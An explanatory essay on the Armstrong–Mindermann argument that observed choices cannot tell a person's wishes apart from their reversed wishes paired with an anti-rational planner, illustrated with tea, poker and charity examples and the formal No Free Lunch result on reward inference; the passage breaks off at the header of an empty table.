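# Can repeated experiments rule out that a person wants the opposite of what they say and choose?

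## What an anti-rational planner is

A person says they prefer tea to coffee, and picks tea whenever someone offers both. The ordinary reading is that they want tea and know how to get it. The opposite reading is that they want coffee but reliably speak and act against that wish. Almost nobody would take the opposite reading seriously, but it is hard to say what rules it out, because it fits the person's choices and statements equally well.

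The puzzle belongs to the study of how to infer what people want from what they do. Economists who use "revealed preference" assume that people choose what they prefer, and infer the preferences from the choices. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a person's goals from their behaviour. They usually assume that the person chooses well, with at most random mistakes. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked what an observer could still infer without any such assumption.

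Armstrong posted *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* on 13 October 2017 and two follow-ups on 31 October. One of these, *Normative assumptions*, contains the question about repeated experiments. He imagined someone who wants a gift, tries to lie about wanting it and botches the lie. He suggested that if one takes expressions of regret at face value, repeats variants of the experiment and favours simple explanations, one can conclude that the person is most likely rational, but he then doubted this conclusion. He also turned the general argument into a paper with Sören Mindermann, a former intern at the institute. The preprint, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, came out in December 2017. The revised version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in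 2018.

### Policy, reward function, planner

A policy, written π, is the rule that determines what an agent does in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong write it as a function from states to actions. A state can include the whole history so far, so the fortieth offer of tea or coffee, after a bad night, counts as its own state.

Speech is part of the policy too. Answering "tea" when a friend asks is an action, just as reaching for the teapot is. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong treats such answers as pure "speech acts" with no intrinsic meaning. People normally take a statement as evidence of what the speaker wants, but doing so assumes that the speaker's words match their wishes, which is the point in dispute.

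A reward function, written R, describes numerically what the agent wants. In the two papers, it assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. If the tea drinker can also choose water, R could be 1 for choosing tea or saying "tea", 0 for choosing water, and −1 for choosing coffee or saying "coffee". Adding a constant to all these numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the order of preference, but multiplying them all by −1 reverses it.

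A planner p maps each reward function R to a policy p(R), which is what a person who wants R will do. The person's skill, bias and forgetfulness are all part of p, not R. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the observer sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's entire policy, which is far more than any real experiment yields, and ask which compatible pair of planner and reward function is the right one. More observation cannot answer this, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do or say, and every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. In the original post, Armstrong set aside one possible exception, the brain's internal wiring. He thought an observer might learn more from it, but only with extra assumptions.

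He calls an assumption that selects one compatible pair over another a "normative assumption". An example is "People mostly mean what they say about drinks." Such an assumption cannot be derived from observation, because all the compatible pairs predict the same observations.

### Reversing both parts

For any planner p, Armstrong defines a reversed planner −p by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

To find out what −p does with a reward function, turn the reward function upside down and feed it to p. Now reverse the reward function as well:

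(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs cancel, and (−p, −R) produces exactly the behaviour that (p, R) produces. Call it the mirror pair.

If p is fully rational, −p is the anti-rational planner, which reliably chooses the worst option by the agent's own reward function. Under R, which ranks tea highest and coffee lowest, the rational planner chooses tea and the anti-rational planner chooses coffee. If the reward function is reversed, so that the person wants coffee most and tea least, the anti-rational planner chooses tea. If the tea then runs out, an onlooker sees both the rational tea lover and the anti-rational coffee lover take water. The tea lover takes it because they like it more than coffee, and the coffee lover because they like it less.

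An anti-rational agent has to be competent, because finding the worst drink every time takes as much knowledge and foresight as finding the best. Missing the best drink now and then takes no skill. In the pseudo-code of the 2017 preprint, where both planners look only at the immediate reward, the programs differ by one word, which makes the anti-rational planner return the action with the smallest reward instead of the largest.

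This distinguishes the anti-rational planner from planners that choose badly in more familiar ways. The table shows what several planners would do given a tea lover's reward function and given its reverse.

| Planner | Tea best, coffee worst | Coffee best, tea worst |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | tea | coffee |
| Noisy | mostly tea | mostly coffee |
| Biased towards a host's suggestion of water | tea, or water if the host suggests it | coffee, or water if the host suggests it |
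| Indifferent | tea | tea |
| Anti-rational | coffee | tea |

A noisy planner makes random errors. In the usual model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so the planner chooses better options more often. Adding noise makes its choices more random, until it picks each of the three drinks a third of the time, but never makes it anti-rational. A tea lover who takes coffee every time must be using information about their preferences to choose against them.

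A biased planner errs in a particular direction under particular conditions. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, the other post of 31 October, uses the example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimates towards it. A simplified shopper values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If someone first asks for the last two digits of the shopper's social security number, the valuation moves to three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of those digits. Digits of 10 give $21.25 on average and digits of 80 give $38.75. Averaging over many trials removes the noise but not this shift. The shopper's valuation still moves in the right direction, though, rising when the keyboard is worth more to them.

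An indifferent planner gives the same policy whatever the reward function is. Reversing its input changes nothing, so it is its own mirror.

Telling these planners apart requires comparing the two columns, which nobody watching one person can do. The observer sees behaviour from only one column and does not know which. "Always tea" fits the rational planner on the left, the anti-rational planner on the right, and the indifferent planner in both.

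### Five accounts of one tea drinker

Armstrong lists five candidate pairs for any person. The pairs are easier to tell apart if the tea drinker has a flaw, so suppose this person pours from the coffee pot when half asleep and then groans.

- The intended pair is the planner and reward function that people would judge a reasonable account of the person. Here they want tea, they are competent when awake, and the coffee was a mistake.
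- In the fully rational pair there are no mistakes. The person wants tea when awake, wants coffee when half asleep, and wants to groan afterwards. The reward function is made to measure: 1 for whatever the person in fact does in each situation and 0 for everything else.
- The fully anti-rational pair is the mirror of the fully rational one. Every act, groan included, is the thing the person least wants to do at that moment.
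- With no preferences, the reward function is constant and an indifferent planner supplies the whole policy.
- In the mirror of the intended pair, the person wants coffee and defeats that wish all day long. They get coffee only when they are too sleepy to defeat themselves properly, and then they groan, which is also against their wishes.

The pairs that assume full rationality, full anti-rationality or no preferences are degenerate, because the same recipes would fit any behaviour. The mirror of the intended pair differs from these because it keeps the intended pair's full account of sleep and slips, and gets only the direction of the person's preferences wrong. It therefore shares whatever makes the intended pair look like serious psychology.

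"Intended" is a more cautious word than "true". Armstrong wrote of a "plausible" or "acceptable" planner and reward function, and added that what this means "is a big question". A commenter on a repost of the essay argued that unless someone built the agent out of a planner and a reward function, no way of splitting it into the two is the true one, though some splits are more useful than others. That may be right, but someone who has to decide what to pour still needs to choose a split.

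### An agent with two buttons

In Armstrong's opening example, the observer knows the whole algorithm. The example is meant to show that the trouble does not come from knowing too little about the person.

An agent H consists entirely of a rule for pressing two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outside observer controls a switch, X. H starts by pressing B(0) and changes buttons each time the observer presses X, until it shuts off after a large number of turns.

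Armstrong offers three possible reward functions for H. R(0) counts presses of B(0). Under R(0), H wants to press B(0), and X overrides H, much as coercive brain surgery might override a person. R(1) counts presses of B(1). Under R(1), X frees H to do what it wants, as if releasing it from tiresome social obligations. R(2) rewards pressing B(0) when X has been pressed an even number of times and B(1) when the number is odd. Under R(2), H is always rational, and X changes what H enjoys.

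Suppose H runs for 100 turns and the observer presses X once, after turn 60. H scores 60 out of 100 under R(0), 40 under R(1) and 100 under R(2), and its code does not determine which score is correct. Each of these three accounts of what H wants also has an opposite, in which H dislikes the presses it seeks in the original.

Readers of the original post objected that H is too simple for it to make sense to ask what it wants. One asked what preferences a pen with a retractable tip has. Another thought a reward function applies only to an agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one that scores best, as a chess program does. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those people have examined least, behave much like H and its buttons, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant. The objection has some force against H as a model of a person, but less against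 the example's purpose, which is to show that a complete description of behaviour can leave open what the agent wants. The chess-program test also involves looking inside the agent, where Armstrong himself acknowledges that extra assumptions might help show what it wants.

### Simple explanations

When several hypotheses fit the same data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. The papers measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A record of a thousand cups of tea has low complexity, because a very short program can print "tea" a thousand times. If a coin toss chose each drink instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record could produce it.

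A simplicity prior favours hypotheses that can be described briefly, typically halving the initial probability for each extra bit in the shortest description. After a person has chosen tea a hundred times, "always tea" and "tea a hundred times, then coffee for ever" fit the record equally well. But the second takes longer to describe because it includes a switch to coffee. If the switch adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the probability of the first, and the hundred choices don't change that ratio. People ordinarily use the same reasoning to dismiss contrived theories that fit the facts.

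The measure depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of the code that translates one language into the other, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could have a single symbol that stands for "tea a hundred times, then coffee for ever". They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, and admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

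We can't count on a simplicity prior to rule out the self-defeating coffee lover too, because a mirror pair adds only two minus signs to the description. Armstrong wrote that he at first thought complexity might help, but then proved a theorem that suggests otherwise.

### Acting on the wrong sign

Every compatible pair gives the same prediction for the next cup, so the differences between pairs don't matter for prediction. They do matter to someone who wants to use the inferred reward function, such as a friend buying the drinks or a program built to help.

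Loss (called regret in the papers) is how much worse an outcome is, by the true reward function, when someone acts on a wrong one. Suppose the true reward function is the tea lover's. A helper who has settled on the mirror pair pours coffee, which is worth −1, where tea would have been worth 1. The loss is 2, the largest possible for a single drink. A helper who had inferred nothing and always poured water would have lost only 1. In general, the policy that is best by −R is the worst by R, as Armstrong and Mindermann note in the course of a proof. A more capable helper will carry the mistake through more thoroughly.

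Pairs that are not exact mirrors can also lead to opposite advice. In *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, an AI can either secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone to enjoy a feast. The injection would change the person's later behaviour. *Rationality and overriding human preferences* gives values for the AI's options under two explanations of that behaviour, both of which fit the same observable facts. If the person is rationally pursuing what they now want, injecting is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 1/2, so the AI should inject. If the drug has forced the behaviour on them against their wishes, injecting is worth 0 and abstaining is still worth 1/2, so it should not.

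The commenter who doubted that there is a true split, writing under the repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, thought the problem was minor. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself in the gut. The reversed reward functions imply that he wanted the stabbing, and he thought this was reason enough to discard them. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to discard, since doing so takes at most one bit of information. He also agreed that the premise "this apparent preference is genuine" is enough to remove the reversed pair, in which both the intended planner and the intended reward are reversed. He was worried about the very many other reward functions that would remain. But only the premise rules out the reversed pair, because that pair also predicts that the man makes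 the sandwich. He knew, or believed he knew, that he did not want to be stabbed, but someone watching him would have to assume it.

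## A person who says tea and picks tea in every trial

An experimenter offers a person tea and coffee twenty times, and the person takes tea twenty times. To find out what this is evidence for, the experimenter has to ask how probable the record would be under each account of the person. That takes a formula for how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-choice rule, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

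P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)).

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes option a, R(a) is the reward of that option, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. P(a) equals exp(βR(a)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all the options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes the ends of the usual scale for β. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one.

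Let R(tea) = 1, R(coffee) = 0 and β = 2. Then

P(tea) = e² / (e² + 1) = 7.389 / 8.389 ≈ 0.881.

The mirror pair reverses both the reward function and the planner, so R(tea) = −1, R(coffee) = 0 and β = −2. The exponent for tea is still (−2) × (−1) = 2, so the probability of choosing tea is still 0.881. This person prefers coffee but is about seven times as likely to choose tea as coffee.

If the trials are independent and the person doesn't change with practice, the probability of picking tea in all twenty is the probability of picking it in one, raised to the twentieth power.

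| Account of the person | β | Tea in one trial | Twenty teas in twenty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, chooses well | 2 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Wants coffee, defeats the wish | −2 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00000095 |
| Wants coffee, chooses well | 2 | 0.119 | about 3 in 10 million million million |
| Wants tea, defeats the wish | −2 | 0.119 | about 3 in 10 million million million |

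The record is about 83,000 times as probable under either of the top two accounts as under coin-flipping, and it practically rules out the bottom two. Repeating the trials is a very good way to rule out the possibility that the person chooses unreliably.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed result under each. Suppose the experimenter began with 90% on the competent tea lover, 1% on the self-defeating coffee lover and 9% on the coin-flipper. After twenty teas, the probabilities are about 98.9%, 1.1% and one in 840,000. The self-defeating coffee lover has become slightly more probable because the probability lost by the coin-flipper is split between the other two in proportion to their starting probabilities. The odds between those two remain 90 to 1. Each trial multiplies them by 0.881/0.881, which is 1, so further trials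 would not change them.

Asking the person before each cup doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. If their answers follow the same rule with the same rewards, and slips in answering are independent of slips in choosing, then twenty answers of "tea" and twenty cups of tea have a probability of about 0.006 under both accounts. The coin-flipper's probability of giving the same results drops to about one in a trillion.

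An observer can use such a record to estimate the product of β and the gap in reward between tea and coffee. A β of 1 with a gap of 2 gives the same probabilities as a β of 2 with a gap of 1, but this ambiguity doesn't matter because doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order. More data improves the estimate. Choosing tea in twenty out of twenty trials suggests a product larger than 2, because a chooser with β = 5 and a gap of 1 would do so with probability 0.874. But the product is positive whether β and the gap are both positive or both negative.

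### The sign of β

The case of the two negative numbers doesn't arise in most research on learning from human choices, because that research doesn't allow β to be negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that train programs on people's judgements, restricts β to zero and above. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) adjust β for each judgement, using a language model to estimate whether the judgement shows a cognitive bias. A suspect judgement moves β towards 0 but never below it. The restriction is surely right for people choosing drinks, but the experimenter assumes it rather than inferring it from the data.

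*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) drops the restriction by giving each of several experts a trust parameter that can be negative, so that a program can flip the answers of an expert who is reliably wrong. The paper also proves that the comparisons determine the rewards and trust parameters only up to a common scaling, which may reverse all their signs. Suppose two tasters always say tea is the better drink and a third always says coffee is. An observer can establish that the third opposes the other two, but not which drink is better, because the answers fit either two good judges and one contrarian or two contrarians and one good judge. Siding with the majority would settle the matter, but it requires the further assumption that the majority judges well.

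Forbidding negative values of β wouldn't be enough anyway. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets choices depend on a default as well, meaning a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its reward. The rule becomes

log-odds of tea = β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)) + default.

A probability of 0.881 corresponds to log-odds of 2. The competent tea lover reaches 2 with β = 2, a reward gap of 1 and no default. Someone who prefers coffee by 1 and has β = 1 reaches it with a default of 3 towards tea, since −1 + 3 = 2. This person has a strong tea habit but is not self-defeating. The paper proves that for any rewards and any non-negative values of β, some set of defaults reproduces every comparison probability exactly, so more comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

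An experimenter could instead try to measure β directly by fixing the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do in a calibration phase. They ask people to answer according to a known reward function and fit β to the answers, using four such functions and five answers for each. With the tea drinker, the experimenter could award points for taking coffee and ask for the highest score possible. If the person then takes coffee every time, this rules out an anti-rational planner only if they want the points, since such a planner would then have chosen tea. In the mirror pair, the person wants a low score but reliably gets a high one, just as they want coffee at home but reliably choose tea.

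Twenty examples can show whether a measure is reversed when the right answers are already known. Horter and colleagues used a language model as a judge that spotted some biases better than others and could be consistently wrong in one direction. They checked it against twenty labelled examples for each type of bias and inverted its verdicts where they were reversed. An experimenter who watches someone pick tea twenty times has no similar record of what the person really wants to check the choices against.

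### New drinks, prices, obstacles and stakes

Twenty identical trials are a poor experiment. If the tea is always on the left, a person who always takes the left cup will pick tea every time. Better trials would swap the cups, add water and cocoa to the tray, lock the tea in a cupboard and leave the key upstairs, or charge for the tea.

Price is the most informative of these because it quantifies the preference. Suppose each extra pound charged for tea lowers its reward by 0.5, and β stays at 2. The table gives the probability of choosing tea under three accounts. The person in the middle column has an anti-rational planner and the exact opposite of the first person's rewards, so they want coffee and also want to get rid of their money. The person in the last column has the same planner and also wants coffee but, like most people, wants to keep their money.

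| Extra price of tea | Wants tea and money, β = 2 | Wants coffee and to lose money, β = −2 | Wants coffee and money, β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| £1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| £2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| £3 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.993 |

The last column describes someone who buys more tea as its price rises, since overpaying is another way of acting against their own wishes. If the person turns down tea at £3 even once, the evidence favours the first account over this one by about 109 to 1. Varied trials therefore do exclude some anti-rational hypotheses, namely those that reverse one wish and leave another unchanged. The coffee reading can still fit the refusal if the planner is anti-rational about drinks and rational about money, but this makes the theory more complicated. The full mirror needs no such change because it matches the first column at every price.

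Adding an obstacle does not rule out the opposite desire either. A person who fetches the key from upstairs knows where the tea is and will take trouble to get it. They could be doing this because they want tea, or because they want to end up with the drink they like least.

Under the noisy-choice rule, raising the stakes does not expose a hidden wish for coffee, though many people would expect it to. Tripling every reward raises the probability of choosing tea from 0.881 to 0.998 for both the tea lover and the self-defeating coffee lover, who picks the worse option more reliably when there is more to lose. People may well stop sabotaging themselves when it really matters, but that is an assumption about planners, and the experimenter needs it before a high-stakes trial can help tell the two apart.

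By the end of these trials, the experimenter knows that the person will get past locked cupboards and pay up to about £2 extra for tea, and can predict what they will do with an untested tray of drinks. The trials don't show whether the person wants tea, because every result so far is equally probable whether they do or not.

### Alice's last hand

The idea that someone wants coffee but always says and picks tea is hard to take seriously. In June 2018, Armstrong acknowledged in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* that his earlier argument about "fully anti-rational" agents felt somewhat abstract, and he offered a more realistic case devised by Xavier O'Rourke.

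Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has four tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the one pair of cards that would give him a straight flush, five consecutive cards of the same suit. Bob has raised, and Alice doesn't have enough money to raise again, so she must either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

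She might treat Bob's cards as a random draw from the 45 she can't see, which would give him a 1 in 990 chance of holding that particular pair. Or she might think he has it because he has played with great confidence. Her goal could be to win money. Or she may want to take Bob home and think he will be in the mood if he wins, in which case she wants to lose as much money to him as she can.

| | Thinks Bob's hand is worse | Thinks Bob's hand is better |
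|---|---|---|
| Wants to win money | call | fold |
| Wants to lose to Bob | fold | call |

If Alice calls, the observer can rule out two of the four combinations. In one of the remaining two she is trying to win, and in the other she is trying to lose. Calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes about Bob's hand. A different belief about his hand allows the opposite goal to lead to the same call, as the minus sign allowed the coffee lover to pick tea.

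Armstrong thought that even watching Alice for longer or asking her what she wants might not reveal her aim. If she wants Bob, she may have played hard for money earlier in the evening because he will enjoy beating a worthy opponent more. If she wants money, she may still go home with Bob as a consolation prize. People also have strong motives to mislead others about whom they desire and how they play poker. One reader wondered whether it would be enough to ask Alice about her beliefs, since a belief and a call together reveal her aim. This would work if she answered honestly. Another reader doubted that Alice has a settled aim, since a person torn between Bob and the money may decide afterwards that she wanted whichever she got.

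The poker example proves less than the tea case. Armstrong claimed only that the two Alices could plausibly behave alike throughout, and an experimenter who dealt the cards could probably tell them apart by giving Alice an unbeatable hand, so that her opinion of Bob's cards no longer matters. If she then calls, her motive is money, and if she folds, her motive is Bob. Armstrong answered proposals of this kind by saying that a richer game also allows richer explanations, with more theories of how Bob will react, more caution about risk and more mixtures of motives. He may be right about any particular group of players. The unbeatable hand certainly can't rule out the reverse of each Alice, such as one who wants to lose but calls and wins by mistake every time.

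### The No Free Lunch result

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all such cases. It is named after results in optimisation showing that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. One part of the theorem is about what an observer can infer, and the other is about what a helper can lose.

As before, the observer knows the whole policy π, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and it allows any reward function in that range and any planner.

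The first part is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function, proves this. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. It can only rule out planners that never return π. If the person drinks tea, for example, their planner can't be one that picks coffee whatever the reward function.

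The second part concerns a helper who has watched the person and now acts for them. The helper's world has the same states and actions, but the actions may have different effects. If the helper follows policy h, V(h, R) is its expected total reward under the reward function R, and V\*(R) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve. The helper's loss is V\*(R) − V(h, R). Let D be the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function. The claim is that, for every h, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least D/2.

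1. Reversing the rewards reverses the total, so V(h, −R) = −V(h, R). This holds because an expected total is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities.
2. The worst policy by R is therefore the best by −R, and by R it scores −V\*(−R). The gap between the best and the worst policy by R is V\*(R) + V\*(−R).
3. Pick the reward function with the widest gap and call it S. There is a widest gap because the gap changes continuously with the numbers in R, and those numbers lie in a bounded range that includes its ends. The gap for S is D.
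4. If S is true, the helper loses V\*(S) − V(h, S). If −S is true, the helper loses V\*(−S) + V(h, S). Add the two losses and V(h, S) cancels, which leaves D.
5. Two numbers that add up to D can't both be smaller than D/2.

By the first part of the theorem, S and −S are both compatible with whatever the person did. A helper who knows the person's whole policy therefore faces the same bound as one who has never met them.

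To illustrate the bound, suppose a helper pours ten cups, each either tea or coffee, and S assigns 1 to each tea and −1 to each coffee, so that D is 20. Pouring ten teas loses nothing if S is true and 20 if −S is true. Pouring seven teas and three coffees loses 6 or 14, respectively. Tossing a fair coin for each cup gives an expected loss of 10 either way, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, where the best anyone can do is alternate between them and give up half of the attainable value. The helper's worst-case loss is therefore at least half of D, and it reaches its maximum, D, if the helper settles on S and serves it perfectly.

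The preprint by Armstrong and Mindermann proves the bound much as above. The published version instead takes it from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with faulty reward sensors. In that paper's setting, the true rewards lie on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, the robot sees only a signal that some fault may have altered, and it cannot exclude any reward function or any fault. If every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the fault is changed to compensate, the signal stays the same. In one example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum signal. It might conclude that the shower signal is false and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake signal is the false one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, a person's behaviour corresponds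 to the signal and the person's biases correspond to the fault.

Everitt and colleagues didn't find their theorem surprising, because if any fault is possible, the signal has no connection with the true reward. They took the result as a reason to state precisely how the two are connected. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from both papers that inferring rewards from behaviour alone relies on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

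The theorem is also about the worst case, and a helper need not plan for that. Suppose that water is back on the tray and is worth 0 under either reading, while the preferred drink is worth 1 and the other −1. Compared with always pouring the preferred drink, a helper who gives the mirror pair a probability of 1% expects to lose 0.02 per cup by pouring tea and 1 per cup by pouring water, and so should pour tea. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the cautious alternative of choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function that the evidence allows. If the evidence allows both readings, a helper following that rule will always pour water. Pouring tea is clearly the better policy, but the helper needs some basis for the 1%. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that working out how likely the behaviour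 is if the person wants tea requires averaging over planners, and the average is undefined until someone says how probable each planner is.

### What more environments can and can't remove

Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning knew before 2017 that behaviour only partly determines the reward function, and they had ways of narrowing it down. If a rational person always takes tea over coffee, an observer can't tell how they rank coffee against water, but can find out by offering only those two. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this method by letting the learner choose the environments in which it watches an agent, as a psychologist might run one mouse through many mazes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two suitable environments are typically enough to determine the reward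 function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gets a similar result for several experts who share a reward function but face different conditions, and notes that one expert in changing conditions would do as well.

All three assume that the agent pursues the reward, either perfectly or with noise of a known form. This fixes the planner, so each new environment adds an equation in which only the reward function is unknown. With enough equations, only one reward function fits, apart from changes of scale or an added constant, which don't affect what the person prefers.

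When the planner p is unknown as well as the reward R, each equation has two unknowns, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. For the mirror pair, (−p)(−R) = p(R) in every environment, so no maze can distinguish the two readings. Knowing the whole policy doesn't help either, because it gives the same information as running every maze.

### Invisible angels

Science has many rival theories that make identical predictions, and this rarely troubles scientists. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives an invented example, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity describes. A physicist may think the angel theory far less likely from the start because it adds angels for no reason, but since both theories make the same predictions, no observation will change the odds between them.

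In physics that hardly matters, because an engineer would get the same orbit for a satellite with either theory. Armstrong adds in a footnote that there could be an exception even here, since someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed. Their belief would rest entirely on the odds they started with.

With preferences, everyone is in that person's position. Armstrong writes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that the whole purpose of inferring a reward function is to satisfy the preferences it describes, which is a different task from predicting behaviour. Physicists can also dismiss the angels by appealing to simplicity, but Armstrong held that the simplest accounts of human behaviour are known to be wrong.

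A reader asked him for two sets of preferences that lead to the same predictions but would have very different consequences if an AI maximised them. Another reader gave the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may want the coffee, if everything they do serves their preferences, or they may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Both explanations predict that they will drink coffee tomorrow morning, but an AI acting on the first would make the coffee, while an AI acting on the second would help them give it up.

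## A donor who gives little, and whether the simpler explanation of him is right

When two accounts of a person predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative odds. People usually set the starting odds with a simplicity prior, which favours the simpler account. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described a case where this prior seems to give the right answer.

A man gives a little money to charity, makes sure that people notice, and chooses charities that do little good. He may care about the poor, but then each of these facts needs an excuse: money is tight, he mentions his gifts to encourage others, and he has never had time to compare charities. Or he may want his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares about the poor. With enough excuses, the first explanation fits his behaviour as well as the second does.

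The second explanation is much shorter, though. Suppose that describing a concern for the poor takes 10 bits, each excuse takes 15, and describing a concern for his image takes 20 (the figures are invented). The first explanation, with its three excuses, then takes 55 bits and the second takes 20. If each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, the starting odds favour the vain donor by 2³⁵ to 1, or about 34 billion to 1.

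Kokotajlo saw two ways to react. Someone who believes the man does care, even though that takes a longer explanation, has found a case where the simpler explanation is wrong. Someone who concludes he doesn't care, because the vain explanation is so much simpler, is using something like Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits) to infer what he wants. Kokotajlo didn't think the case counted against the razor, but he was open to persuasion.

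Suppose a researcher varies the trial by letting the man give anonymously, and he gives nothing. A defender of the caring explanation can add that the man distrusts charities that don't publish their donors' names, but this takes another 15 bits, while the vain explanation needs no addition. Varied experiments and a preference for simpler explanations can therefore make a desire less and less credible, even if someone can always invent another excuse for it.

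This conclusion is less certain than the odds suggest, because the number of bits an excuse adds depends on what else the description contains. Many people put off comparing charities and give more when someone is watching. A description of the whole town would have to include these habits anyway, and might need only two more bits to apply each of them to this man. The explanation that he cares would then take 16 bits and become the shorter one.

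### The mirror of the vain donor

If we accept the explanation that the donor is vain, we can reverse both its parts. In the reversed version, he wants his friends and himself to think him heartless, and he wants to be rid of his money. Because his planner is anti-rational, he fails at both. He makes small, conspicuous gifts, his friends think well of him, and he keeps most of what he earns.

If the reversal adds 10 bits, this explanation takes 30, which is still 25 bits shorter than the caring explanation. The simplicity prior used to dismiss the caring donor therefore also favors the would-be villain over him, by about 34 million to 1. Few people persuaded by the argument for vanity would accept this one, but both arguments use the same prior and the same record of donations.

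A friend who wanted to help the donor would need to know which explanation is right. If the donor cares about the poor, the friend should find him a better charity. If he cares about his image, the friend should get his name on a donor wall for as little money as possible. If he wants the opposite of what he says and chooses, the friend should empty the donor's bank account and tell everyone that he never cared about the poor.

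### Building the rivals from his behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a simplicity prior has this problem with every account of every person. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x in bits, and the argument starts with any compatible pair (p, R), such as the vain donor's planner and reward function.

1. Apply p to R. The result is π, the donor's policy. The instruction "apply the first part to the second" is the same whatever the pair is.
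2. To build the pair with no preferences, wrap π in an indifferent planner and attach a reward function that is 0 everywhere.
3. To build the fully rational pair, write a reward function that takes a situation and an act, runs π to find out what the donor does in that situation, and returns 1 if the act matches and 0 if it doesn't. Attach a greedy planner, which tries every available act and picks the one with the highest immediate reward. It needs no foresight because the reward for each act arrives at once.
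4. To build the fully anti-rational pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the fully rational pair.

Each recipe adds a fixed set of instructions, which doesn't grow with the complexity of the person. Let c be the most that any of these conversions, or the reversal of a pair, can add to the length of any pair. Then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. They can't be shorter than it, because they are compatible too.

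A degenerate pair needn't list what the donor does, so it can stay short as the data grow. One reader of Kokotajlo's argument expected more data to expose these pairs, because a list of the donor's actions would get longer while a description of his motives stayed short. But Step 1 starts from the shortest pair, and if that pair describes his motives, the degenerate pair contains the same description and uses it only to produce his behaviour.

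The mirror pair needs an even shorter argument. Reversing both parts of (p, R) adds at most c bits, and reversing them again brings back the original, so

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c and K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

The two lengths differ by at most c in one direction or the other.

The theorem's significance depends mostly on c being small. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language "c-reasonable" if none of the conversions adds more than c bits, and "reasonable" if that holds for a c that seems intuitively low enough. They support the assumption by pointing out how simple the conversions are. A greedy planner, for example, needs a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best act so far. It is hard to imagine a practical programming language in which these would take much code, though the theorem fails in languages contrived to break it.

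### A ten-bit penalty

Suppose the mirror pair is 10 bits longer than the intended pair. The intended pair then starts with odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in its favor. No trial changes these odds, so they are the same after a million trials.

The table compares this with an ordinary rival that starts with an advantage because it is 10 bits shorter than the intended pair. But the rival gives each observed result half the probability that the intended pair does.

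| Trials | Intended pair against its mirror | Intended pair against the shorter rival |
|---|---|---|
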